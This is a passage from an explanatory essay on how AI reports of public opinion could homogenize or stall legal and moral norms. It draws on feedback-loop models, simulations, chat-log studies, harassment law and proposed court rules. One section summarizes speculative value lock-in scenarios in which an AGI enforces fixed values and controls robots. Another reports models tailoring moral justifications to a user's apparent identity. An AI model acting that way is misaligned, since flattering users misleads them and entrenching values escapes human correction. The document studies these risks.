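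The two models predict different amounts of homogenization. With a weight of 0.3 on the AI model, preferences 10 units apart produce styles that stay 7 apart permanently, whereas in the opening example the gap fell to 1.7 within five years and kept shrinking. Which prediction applies depends on whether AI changes only what people do or also what they prefer. A shop owner who copies four weeks from a chatbot but still thinks six would be fairer could return to six later. If the owner comes to see six as excessive, there is no reason to go back. The long-run result therefore depends heavily on whether AI changes opinions for weeks or longer, and the experimental evidence on that is still limited.

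Thejaswi and colleagues also model why people conform. In their model, a writer gains from using the expected style, loses something by departing from their own style, and values being different from others. Writers weigh only their own gains and losses, but when one moves toward the expected style, every other writer also becomes less distinctive. As a result, those who conform do so more than is best for the group.

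Let b be the benefit of the expected style, c the cost of giving up one's own and θ the value of being different. If all authors are alike and b is greater than 2θ,

λ chosen = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c) and λ best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c).

If b is 3 and the other two are 1, authors choose a λ of two-thirds when one-half would be best for the group. Diversity, measured by squared distances, would be 2.25 times as high at one-half. If nobody values difference, θ is 0 and the two formulas agree, so convergence does no harm.

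That last case matters for legal standards, because sharing a rule is often useful. A seller who ships to ten towns saves trouble if all ten have the same refund period. Variety can still benefit others if people in neighboring towns learn from one that allows six weeks that shops can afford it. The paper doesn't discuss refund rules or moral norms, and its formula only helps someone who can put a value on what others learn from such an example.

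Personal models preserved the most variety in the paper's simulations of 100 authors. The final diversity score was 0.057 when retraining gave no special weight to an author's own writing and 0.171 when it used only that writing. But personal models would be a poor solution for a legal standard. A landlord and a tenant need the same notice period, and a model trained only on one party's views would present those views as normal. Qiu and colleagues add that personal models only shrink the echo chamber to one person and one AI, which can still lock each other in. The two papers are compatible because personal models can produce freezing without homogenization, making each person's view harder to change while preserving differences between people.

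Thejaswi and colleagues tested their formulas only on simulated authors. The formulas leave out a writer's colleagues, readers and everything else that influences how people write. The researchers call for long-term studies that measure λ in real writers.

### Simulated people who consult an AI

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which opinions were sentences, not numbers as in the equations. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court earlier.

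In each round, the authority read everyone's statement and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their statements, following an instruction about how much to trust the authority. They believed it was an expert, although its only information came from their statements. Another model placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting opinions gave similar results. On the question about Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and converged around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

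The convergence fits the theory, but the position doesn't. An authority that simply averaged opinions would have kept the group near 0.5. Something else moved it to 0.9, and the model's own leanings are an obvious candidate. Later simulations with AI agents make this more likely:

- In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents usually reached agreement, but where they ended up depended little on where they started.
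- *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) ran the same simulation with two models. Agents using Llama mostly drifted toward agreeing with the statement under discussion, whereas those using Gemma stayed split about evenly between the two extremes for all 100 rounds.
- *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that each model misread other agents' opinions in a characteristic direction. Agents who believed whatever they heard accumulated this error.
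- *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) concludes that the final opinion depends on the chosen model's own bias and the wording of the prompts, and hardly at all on who talks to whom.

These results weaken the simulation as evidence about people. It shows what happens when copies of one small model talk to another copy, and a different model might have stayed divided. But the results also point to a danger in the loop itself. If a model misreads opinions in the same direction each time it summarizes them, a community that relies on its summaries could drift that way even if nobody in it started with that view.

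Simulations also give different results for how a few stubborn agents affect the rest. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, making 10 percent of the agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion, but it cut the share of runs that reached agreement from about 91 to 17 percent with one model and from 100 percent to zero with another. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the majority moved steadily toward a stubborn minority as the minority grew from 5 to 40 percent. If people behave at all like either group of agents, those who never consult a chatbot could have a disproportionate effect.

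### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models through a free website. The version they used covers a year and contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

The test measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote. One AI model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and software arranged nearly 5.5 million concepts into a tree with related ones on the same branch. Another model picked out the 2.5 percent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The main measure, lineage diversity, is higher when two concepts drawn at random tend to be farther apart in the tree.

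The researchers tested two predictions. If AI makes ideas more alike, diversity should fall over time. If retraining on users' data drives the fall, diversity should also start to fall faster when a new version of a model replaces the old one. They looked for a sudden bend in the trend at each replacement, because most other influences on users change gradually.

The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. The direction for GPT-3.5 depended on the measure, with diversity rising significantly on three of the six measures and falling significantly on two. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they say this shift would not explain the difference in value-laden concepts.

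The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three version changes in the data. The other measures mostly agreed for two of the changes but were inconclusive for the third, GPT-3.5's January 2024 update.

The overall trend could have changed because different people were using the website, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users. They estimated how the diversity of each user's conversations changed after an update, controlling for date, language, conversation length and other differences. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

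| Measure of diversity | Trend over time with GPT-3.5 | p-value for the effect of an update on each user |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | Up | 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, without automated use | Up | 0.35 |
| Depth diversity, value-laden concepts | Down | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | Not significant | 0.04 |
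| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | Up | 0.03 |

A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if updates had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Both significant results come from measures that Qiu and colleagues treat as secondary because these measures ignore how topics are related. Neither result would remain significant after the strictest common correction for running six tests, though that correction is harsh for measures that overlap as much as these do. The researchers call this moderate support for the second prediction and describe their evidence as early-stage.

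Later studies of chat logs give further reasons for caution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a study by researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft, followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users through 2024. Individual users changed little over six months, but the behavior of the whole population changed considerably, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same is true of WildChat, trends in the whole collection are weak evidence about whether AI changed anyone's ideas, and the tests on individual users, which had the weaker results, deserve the most weight.

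Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with a larger version of WildChat and found that WildChat overrepresents experienced users who write a lot of code and fiction. Copilot users covered about 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of tasks and subjects in the last quarter of their use than in the first, while less active WildChat users covered more. The narrowing in Copilot could simply mean that people had learned what they wanted a chatbot for.

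*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), another study of WildChat, reports that users usually settle into fixed ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing departed from these habits, which the researchers interpret as renewed exploration. This does not directly contradict Qiu's result, because these users chose to try a different model, while Qiu and colleagues studied updates within one model family. People can also phrase requests in new ways without having new ideas.

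What people type into a chatbot is also a poor measure of the norms they live by. A person may ask about fewer moral topics while holding the same moral views as before, or may ask about many and accept the chatbot's answer on every one. A fall in the diversity of concepts would look the same whether the model had learned from users' data, as the loop requires, or had become better at certain tasks.

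Qiu and colleagues recommend randomized experiments. AI companies are best placed to run them, because they could give an update to some users and delay it for others. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen people. To test the loop on a legal standard, experimenters would also have to ask both groups what they consider reasonable, and then train a new model on each group's writing.

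## Value lock-in and stalled moral progress

Qiu and colleagues studied one year of conversations, which is too short to show whether a society's values have stopped changing. Writers often call that danger "value lock-in", but they use the phrase both for a chatbot that still describes families in the terms of an earlier decade and for a whole civilization that keeps the same values for millions of years. A legal standard that lags behind public opinion is much closer to the first case.

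### From outdated models to fixed civilizations

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on a language model preserves "older, less-inclusive understandings". Social movements try to change how people talk, and a model trained on earlier text does not reflect the change. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote about them sooner and returned to articles on earlier cases. A model trained before then would have had less chance to learn that people saw these events as connected. Movements that journalists ignore leave even less text to train on. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up.

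Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, added that an outdated model could hold back social change. English speakers used to call an unnamed doctor "he" by default and now often say "she" or "they", and gay people have reclaimed the former slur "queer". Such changes could become harder if people write with a model that tends to produce the older usage. Weidinger and colleagues also gave an early description of the feedback loop through training data. They proposed updating the model continually. In research they cite, models did worse on text from after their training period, and training them on newer text helped but making them larger did not.

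The philosopher William MacAskill gave the phrase a wider meaning in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he used it for any event after which one set of values, or one group of them, lasts "for an extremely long time". Possible causes include a world government, a dominant AI that follows fixed rules, and the first settlers of space, whose laws might bind everyone who came later. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can be shaped while it is hot but may eventually set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this image, namely that society is still fairly easy to change, that people can shape its future values, and that societies tend to start flexible and become rigid.

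Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman tried to define value lock-in precisely in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). The title refers to artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can do. MacAskill quotes their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Global value lock-in is the moment after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as these actors' values stay within the smaller set.

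MacAskill now finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". But rulers who could change course at any time might never want to.

| | Slow legal norm | Value-lock (Bender and colleagues) | Value lock-in (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
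| What stays the same | One standard, such as a refund period | The norms in a model's training text | The values that guide a civilization |
| How long it lasts | Years or decades | Until developers update the model | An extremely long time |
| What could still change it | A statute, a ruling or a shift in opinion | Newer training text | Perhaps nothing |

### What separates a slow norm from a fixed civilization

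Suppose US courts kept four weeks as the reasonable refund period for thirty years because they all relied on AI answers, although most buyers had come to want six. The norm would be entrenched, but Congress could still replace it with a statute, and Americans could look at other countries to see whether six weeks worked there.

This would become value lock-in in MacAskill's sense only if the stagnation reached most important norms, including the principles people use to criticize other norms. It would also have to reach every powerful country, because a rival with different values could set an example or win a war. It would have to survive new generations, inventions and disasters, and the people in power would have to stay committed to the same values.

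MacAskill describes technologies that might make value lock-in possible. A government that dominated the world could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that AGI control of military and police robots. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check whether the goals of later versions had changed. Rulers might also live indefinitely or make AI copies of themselves.

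New technology could also change how values pass between generations. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may partly work the same way. If most new minds are AI systems and designers choose their preferences, each generation could start with the norms of the one before. This resembles the loop in legal standards, since developers already train new models partly on older models' output. But a model that outputs a refund period can't enforce it, and parents still can't choose what their children will believe.

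These scenarios are speculative. MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the long-term future could be will fall by about a third this century, but this is a personal judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He also thinks that MacAskill's book confuses a takeover by one power with open competition, which might gradually favor whichever values spread best. The book proposes institutions that would limit this competition and protect a variety of values. It acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", because society may have to fix some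 institutions in place to keep its values from becoming fixed. Hanson fears that a central power strong enough to limit competition would be more likely to freeze values itself.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that short periods of entrenchment can lead to longer ones. For example, a government might use ten secure years to develop ways of staying in power for a hundred. Legal standards that change slowly do not give anyone that kind of power, so a finding that AI slows changes in negligence law would be very weak evidence about the chance of lock-in across a civilization.

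### How AI could stall progress without a takeover

A more modest argument requires neither AGI nor a world government:

1. Moral progress has often begun with views that few people held.
2. When AI measures a standard, it reports what most people thought or wrote in the past.
3. Courts, employers and the public give that report authority.
4. People with minority views therefore lose a way to make those views the standard.

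Sexual harassment law is a good test because it grew from an activist idea into settled law within a few decades, and its central question is what a reasonable person would find abusive. Bender and colleagues also cite the #MeToo movement, in which many women publicly described harassment by powerful men, as an example of norms that a model could miss.

### How sexual harassment became unlawful

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of sex but does not mention sexual harassment. Feminist activists invented the term in the mid-1970s, and feminist lawyers and scholars turned it into a legal claim. Kerns's *A Feminist Perspective* describes how, over about thirty years, courts came to recognize the claim as an established form of sex discrimination. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that harassment severe or pervasive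 enough to make the workplace abusive can break the law even if the worker loses no pay.

Some courts decided what was abusive by looking at what society tolerated. In *Rabidue v. Osceola Refining Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court rejected a woman's claim about a coworker's obscene remarks and pictures of naked women at work. The majority asked how a reasonable person would react, and thought the pictures could have little effect in a society that openly displayed erotica. One judge dissented, arguing that the court should ask how a reasonable woman would react.

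In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), another appeals court adopted the dissenter's approach in the case of a woman who had received unwanted love letters from a coworker. The court worried that harassers could go on harassing simply because their conduct was common. It also expected the standard to change as women's views changed.

The "reasonable woman" standard did not settle how much harassment the law would tolerate. Saylor Academy's *A Sample Case of Workplace Hostility* describes *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), in which Teresa Harris sued over comments by the company's president. The trial court agreed that some of the comments would offend a reasonable woman but ruled against Harris because they would not seriously affect such a woman's psychological well-being. The Supreme Court then held that workers do not have to prove psychological harm. McGowan (1995) argues in *What's Sex Got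 to Do with It* that courts required "severe or pervasive" harassment because they assumed that society wanted to protect flirtation at work.

### Where new moral views come from

Harassment law supports the claim that moral progress often begins with a minority. The few people who coined the term were objecting to common conduct. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, which religious dissenters took up as a cause in the 18th century. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes the book's praise for the abolitionist Benjamin Lay, whom many people thought eccentric, and its call for "morally motivated heretics" who can endure ridicule.

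These examples come from successful movements that most people now admire. Other minorities, such as the eugenicists who promoted forced sterilization, have campaigned for policies that later generations consider terrible. A measure that slowed every new moral view would slow harmful ones too. This history is a reason to give new views a hearing, but not to assume that a minority is right.

### Would a model have reported the old majority?

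A language model trained on text up to 1974 could not have learned the term "sexual harassment". A survey from that year would have had a similar problem, because people cannot easily report a standard they have no concept for. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues that concepts such as "brain death" affect how new technology changes morality. The concept of sexual harassment did not depend on a new technology, but it too changed morality, because it let women describe what had seemed to be separate private troubles as a single wrong.

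By the 1980s, a measure could have helped either side, depending on whose views it covered. In a 1981 *Harvard Business Review* survey by Eliza Collins and Timothy Blodgett, senior managers showed little recognition of harassment. A model trained mostly on such managers' writing might have supported the majority in *Rabidue*. But a model trained on enough women's writing, and prompted to answer separately as men and as women, as with Arbel's personas, might have revealed a disagreement that the judges overlooked.

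It therefore matters a great deal whose writing a model learns from. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on web pages linked from Reddit, where 67 percent of US users in 2016 were men, according to Bender and colleagues. Another large training set excluded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues argue that this filter would reduce the influence of online LGBTQ communities. It could also have removed women's accounts of harassment.

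Developers now replace models far more often than Bender and colleagues expected, but each new model still learns from years of older text. Current models may even have newer values than the public. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that researchers had already shown to a representative sample of Americans. Compared with these Americans, most models gave more weight to care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers.

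This is evidence against the claim that AI always reports past majorities. But a model that differs from the public is not necessarily ahead of it. Nobody knows whether people will come to care less about loyalty and authority, and the next important moral view may concern something developers have never considered.

### Who has to justify a departure from public opinion

People seem willing to take AI's moral advice seriously. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dillion and colleagues, who found that people can rate a model's moral advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's. But people can rate advice highly without following it, and researchers have not yet measured how much weight judges give to AI.

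An AI report on lay opinion might put pressure even on a judge who does not defer to AI. Arbel hopes that measuring lay opinion will expose when judges depart from it, so that they have to justify doing so. Such a measure could have helped the dissenting judge in *Rabidue* if it had shown that the majority misunderstood what people would tolerate. In *Ellison*, however, the court wanted to protect women from conduct that was common. A report that most people considered the letters harmless would have put more pressure on the court to defend its decision.

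The *Ellison* court explained its reasons and might well have ruled the same way, but a less confident judge might not have. A personnel manager who never has to publish reasons could just follow the report, and most harassment complaints reach a manager long before they reach a court.

### Which routes to change would remain

The lawyers who first established sexual harassment as a legal claim argued that a boss who demands sex from a woman because she is a woman treats her differently because of her sex, which Title VII already forbade. They did not have to prove that most people objected to harassment, so a measure of public opinion has little bearing on their argument. Such a measure matters more when deciding what a reasonable person would find abusive. AI would probably have done more to slow the doctrine's later growth than to prevent its creation.

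Reformers also had routes outside the courts. In 1991, Anita Hill told the Senate that Clarence Thomas, then a Supreme Court nominee, had sexually harassed her. Kerns writes that the hearings brought discussion of harassment into the open, in the media and around office water coolers. #MeToo later drew wide attention to it again.

Still, reports about the majority could weaken a movement in all of these places, even if the reports were accurate. Let p be the share of people who hold a new moral view, s the rate at which they persuade others, and c the share of supporters who give up each year. Then

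next p = p + s × p × (1 − p) − c × p.

If s is greater than c, support settles at 1 − c/s. If s is 0.5 and c is 0.2, a view that starts with 5 percent support passes 50 percent in the fourteenth year and settles at 60 percent. If an AI keeps telling people that most others disagree, and this raises c, the share who give up, to 0.3, support settles at 40 percent instead. Because support then never reaches a majority, the AI's report is correct every year, and retraining the model on newer data would not help.

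If a scandal lifted support above 50 percent, the AI would start reporting the new view as the majority view. If the share who give up then returned to 0.2, support would settle at 60 percent and stay there after people had forgotten the scandal. The same community could therefore settle at either level, depending on one past event.

These numbers are invented, and researchers have not tested whether AI reports make people abandon moral views. Reports could also strengthen those views, since someone who thought they were alone might become more committed after learning that 40 percent of people agree with them.

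### Why some norms should change slowly

A standard that changed with every shift in opinion would be hard to follow. An employer writing a harassment policy and a worker deciding whether to complain both need some idea of how a court will judge the conduct next year.

Slow change can also protect past moral progress. Once most people reject harassment, a campaign to make it acceptable again would start with minority support. An AI that reported the majority view would hold that campaign back, just as it might have held back the first campaigns against harassment. We cannot tell from the number of people who hold a view whether its spread would be an improvement.

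A norm worth protecting may still have faults. Schultz (1998), in *Reconceptualizing Sexual Harassment*, criticized the new harassment doctrine for focusing on sexual conduct, and traced this focus partly to early feminist ideas and cases. An AI that preserved the 1990s standard would have protected women against a return to 1970s standards but made Schultz's reform harder. Communities sometimes entrench a norm deliberately, as with the constitutional rights that Crootof discusses, but an AI measure could entrench norms that nobody had chosen to protect.

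### How AI could speed up moral change

Technology has often changed moral views. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* replies to the researchers Danaher and Sætra, who identified six ways this happens. Technology can add options, make decisions easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, and change how they see a situation.

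By some estimates, contraception cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85 percent a year to less than 5 percent. Many societies came to accept sex before marriage partly because this risk fell, not only because a minority won an argument.

AI could change how hard it is to complain about harassment. A worker who describes a supervisor's behavior to a chatbot can quickly learn that other people call it harassment, which nobody could have told her in 1970. The chatbot can also explain her rights and help her write a complaint, which reduces her employer's advantage. In the model above, if AI raised the rate of persuasion from 0.5 to 0.75, support would settle at 60 percent even if 30 percent of supporters gave up each year. But a chatbot that sides with its users might also tell the supervisor that the behavior was harmless.

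New options can create new duties too. Danaher and Sætra observe that when phones were fixed to a wall, people had a ready excuse for missing a call, but now they may have to explain why they did not answer. Cheap radios had a similar effect on the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. If AI can cheaply check a prescription for dangerous errors, courts may decide that a reasonable doctor would use it. The standard of care would then rise because of AI, even if AI models kept reporting the old one.

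AI might also help people reason about morality. MacAskill's book treats reason, reflection and empathy as the most important ways to improve moral views, and a chatbot can explain an opposing view or point out a contradiction. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research in which models' judgments of particular cases did not match their stated principles. In other research, models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. A model that does this might only give people better arguments for what they already believe. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has caused much moral change in the past. Teng and colleagues showed that a short chatbot conversation can change moral judgments, but they tested persuasion, not whether people reasoned better.

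Faster change might also come with less public debate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for crisis management, explains that new technology may leave people unsure how to judge a situation, start a public controversy, or quietly change their routines. Harassment law developed through decades of controversy in which each side had to give reasons, whereas the refund loop would mostly change routines, as sellers copied a number into their terms. A norm could improve that way, but fewer people would notice the change or know how to challenge it.

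### What counts as moral progress

Anyone who says that moral progress has stalled assumes that some changes would be improvements. Danaher and Sætra avoid this assumption by studying only what people believe and do, and leaving open whether moral truth changes.

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For them, moral progress means people's views come closer to the truth. If harassment was already wrong in 1960, an AI that froze society's views then would have preserved a mistake, even if nearly everyone was content. But a realist need not object to every frozen norm, because some current norms may already be right.

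Moral relativists think right and wrong depend on a community's own standards. On the simplest version, a community that keeps its norms makes no mistake, so "stalled progress" has little meaning. But a relativist can still object to how AI presents norms. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that any fixed choice of morality for a model "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". A relativist might therefore accept a town that keeps its own refund norm for a century, but object to a chatbot that presents another town's norm as what everyone considers reasonable. The relativist's main concern would be that AI makes different communities' norms more alike, while a moral realist may worry more that it stops norms from changing.

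People can reject realism without becoming relativists of this kind. Someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes rather than facts can still condemn harassment and oppose whatever would have kept it lawful. Others define progress by how a change comes about. On one such view, a change is progress if people would endorse it after learning the relevant facts and hearing from those it affects. Informed people might still disagree, and Forethought's *Better Futures* includes an argument against expecting moral views to converge.

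A definition based on how people reach their views would make the worry about AI easier to test, because researchers would not first have to decide which standard was right. They could give two groups the same new evidence about the effects of harassment, and show only one group an AI report of what most people find acceptable. If the views of the group that saw the report responded less to the evidence, the report would have weakened the process by which people correct their standards.

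## Ways to keep the measure independent of what it measures

Most proposed remedies act on one step of the loop, by improving what a model reports, leading people to rely on the report less, or changing what later models learn. Researchers have tested few of them. Many depend on knowing what the community would think without AI, which becomes harder to find out as more people consult AI.

### Date labels and fast-moving topics

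To deal with democratic lag, Arbel proposes labeling each model with its training cutoff date. A judge who sees that the training text ends before a major change in attitudes can then give the model's answer less weight. Where attitudes are shifting rapidly, Arbel advises against using models at all.

The label still understates the age of most training text, and opinion can move quickly. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Volokh (2019) cites polls in which opinion on in vitro fertilization reversed within nine years. In 1969, 26 percent of respondents approved of it and 62 percent disapproved. By 1978, 60 percent approved and 28 percent disapproved. If opinion had shifted evenly, a model built in 1978 and labeled with that year, but trained on text that was on average five years old, would have reported about 41 percent approval and 47 percent disapproval.

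Avoiding fast-moving topics is safer, but it requires knowing which topics those are, and the surest way to find out is a new survey.

### Replacing models on a schedule

Volokh imagines AI programs that decide cases, and sees little reason to give them the life tenure that protects US federal judges from pressure. He proposes replacing each program every three years. Human evaluators would compare opinions by rival programs without knowing which program wrote which, and choose the most persuasive. As new evaluators joined the panel, its choices would reflect changes in public values. Volokh suggests that the law might then adapt faster than it does now, because influential human judges tend to keep the values they learned decades earlier.

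He does not want courts to follow every passing mood, so the evaluators would serve staggered eighteen-year terms. On a panel of nine, one seat would open every two years, so replacing a majority would take about ten years. The pace of legal change would depend more on the panel than on the age of the software.

Replacing the model addresses the first step of the loop, the model's report. This fails if the evaluators have absorbed their views from the outgoing model, because after reading its opinions for years, they might be more easily persuaded by a successor that agreed with it. Volokh also acknowledges that reliance on AI judges could leave far fewer people who know the law well.

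Money is a more ordinary obstacle for courts that buy AI systems. Crootof argues that these systems will stay out of date unless rules require frequent updates, the software has a planned end date and the budget covers both. More money would not remove every limit of retraining. In the earlier example of two communities, retraining their shared model every year kept the norms changing but did not restore the difference between the communities.

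### Disclosure and the new court rules

Arbel wants courts that use a model to disclose the model, the prompt and any personas, so that each side can try alternatives. Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which governs court-appointed experts, could provide the procedure. Disclosure may lead a judge to rely less on an answer by showing how easily it changes. It has already worked in scholarship, where Grimmelmann and colleagues used Arbel and Hoffman's prompt to show that a newer model reversed the reading of the prenuptial agreement.

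Prompt wording can affect the result even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that a change in wording can make simulated answers match individuals better but fit the population's overall spread of answers less well. Suppose 60 percent of people consider four weeks reasonable for a refund and 40 percent say six. A prompt that makes the model answer four weeks for everyone matches 60 percent of individuals but leaves out the minority's answer. A prompt that produces both answers in the right proportions, but assigns them to people at random, matches only 52 percent. A lawyer could honestly call either prompt the more accurate one, so the judge needs to know whether accuracy means matching individuals or matching the overall spread.

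If anyone can run a court's AI program, an advocacy group can test it for bias without asking the government to do so. But Volokh warns that litigants could also run thousands of versions of the same facts and submit whichever one triggers a favorable mistake. Disclosure also doesn't expose an error that all models share, because an opponent who tries five other models will get the same wrong answer.

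The court rules of 2026 mostly address a different problem, which is false or unreliable material:

- Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people without lawyers to verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Violations can cost them the case.
- New York's courts tell lawyers that they must verify every citation but need not disclose their use of AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).
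- A UK judge has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, as So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, reports. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, had recommended this.

A lawyer could check every citation in a brief and still rely on a chatbot for what the brief says about reasonable notice. The UK instruction comes closer to what Arbel wants, since experts often tell courts what is normal in a trade or profession.

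A proposed federal rule of evidence would go further. As first drafted, Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule instead of moving it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, as well as fair notice to the other side. Commenters had disagreed about whether courts needed the rule yet. Some, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

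The rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if adopted, the rule would cover only evidence that a party offers at trial, not a judge in chambers who asks a chatbot about landscaping or a landlord who asks one about notice.

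### Using more than one model

Volokh also proposes panels of AI programs with separate designs, which would decide factual questions only by a unanimous or supermajority vote. He reasons that several decision-makers are less likely than one to go badly wrong, and that relying on a single design is too risky. Separate designs would also leave a backup if one program proved easy to hack or exploit. If three programs are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together in only 2.8 percent of cases. But if all three learned the same mistakes from the same web text, they will be wrong together 10 percent of the time. The Duke survey suggests that models from different companies do share errors. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak proof of accuracy, though disagreement is a useful warning that a question needs more evidence.

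Separate models for separate communities would address homogenization more directly. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, local AIs that learned from people with direct knowledge were always better than no AI. In practice, someone would have to decide where one community ends and another begins, and small communities may write too little to train a model. Arbel suggests asking a general model to answer as members of different groups, then checking how much its judgments differ. But Arbel warns that accuracy falls quickly as personas combine more characteristics, so this method cannot replace talking to the people concerned.

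Another approach is pluralistic alignment, which trains a model to represent a range of values instead of a single average or preferred view. If asked about refunds, such a model might report that most people accept four weeks but a large minority expects six. A shop owner would then have less reason to treat four weeks as the only normal choice. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about this approach, and group it with ordinary preference training because both adjust one model to all its users together. Even a model that reported the range perfectly could present people's own views back to them as new evidence.

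Researchers disagree about whether personal models would help. Thejaswi and colleagues find that these models can preserve differences between writers, while Qiu and colleagues object that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both can be right, since personal models could keep people different from one another while making each person's views harder to change.

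Qiu's formula suggests that lock-in is harder in the small chambers. With 100 people and one AI, lock-in requires trust of just over 0.1 in each direction. With one person and one AI, the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1, so if trust is equal in both directions, each must treat the other's estimate as more reliable than its own. A user might trust a model that much if it has detailed information about them, but neither paper measures this.

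### Keeping unusual claims in court

In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, Alexander proposes remedies aimed at how lawyers use predictions, since they may turn away any client whose claim has a low score. She suggests training prediction software more heavily on new arguments that won. She adapts the idea from OpenAI, which gave GPT-3, an early language model, extra training on texts chosen to counter its harmful biases.

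Suppose courts have heard 1,000 claims of a new kind and 50 succeeded. If the software counts each win five times, the estimated chance of success rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. The lawyer in the earlier example, who needed a 20 percent chance to expect a profit from a $60,000 fee, would now take the case. But the true chance is still 5 percent, so the lawyer would spend $12,000 to earn an average of $3,000. Lawyers who noticed would stop trusting the scores. Reporting the unweighted estimate with a separate warning that few similar cases exist would avoid this problem, but it would give the lawyer less reason to accept the client.

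Alexander also proposes that no firm refuse a case on a score alone. This protects people whose cases have one damaging fact, such as an old criminal record in an eviction case, but other strengths that a lawyer might see. However, a lawyer who reads the whole file may still conclude that the case will lose money. Her third proposal addresses this problem by having government agencies study which claims private lawyers avoid and bring some of those cases themselves. This depends on who is in power, because government lawyers usually argue for their administration's positions. Alexander offers all three proposals as untested ideas for a field that was still immature in 2023.

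### Recording where text came from

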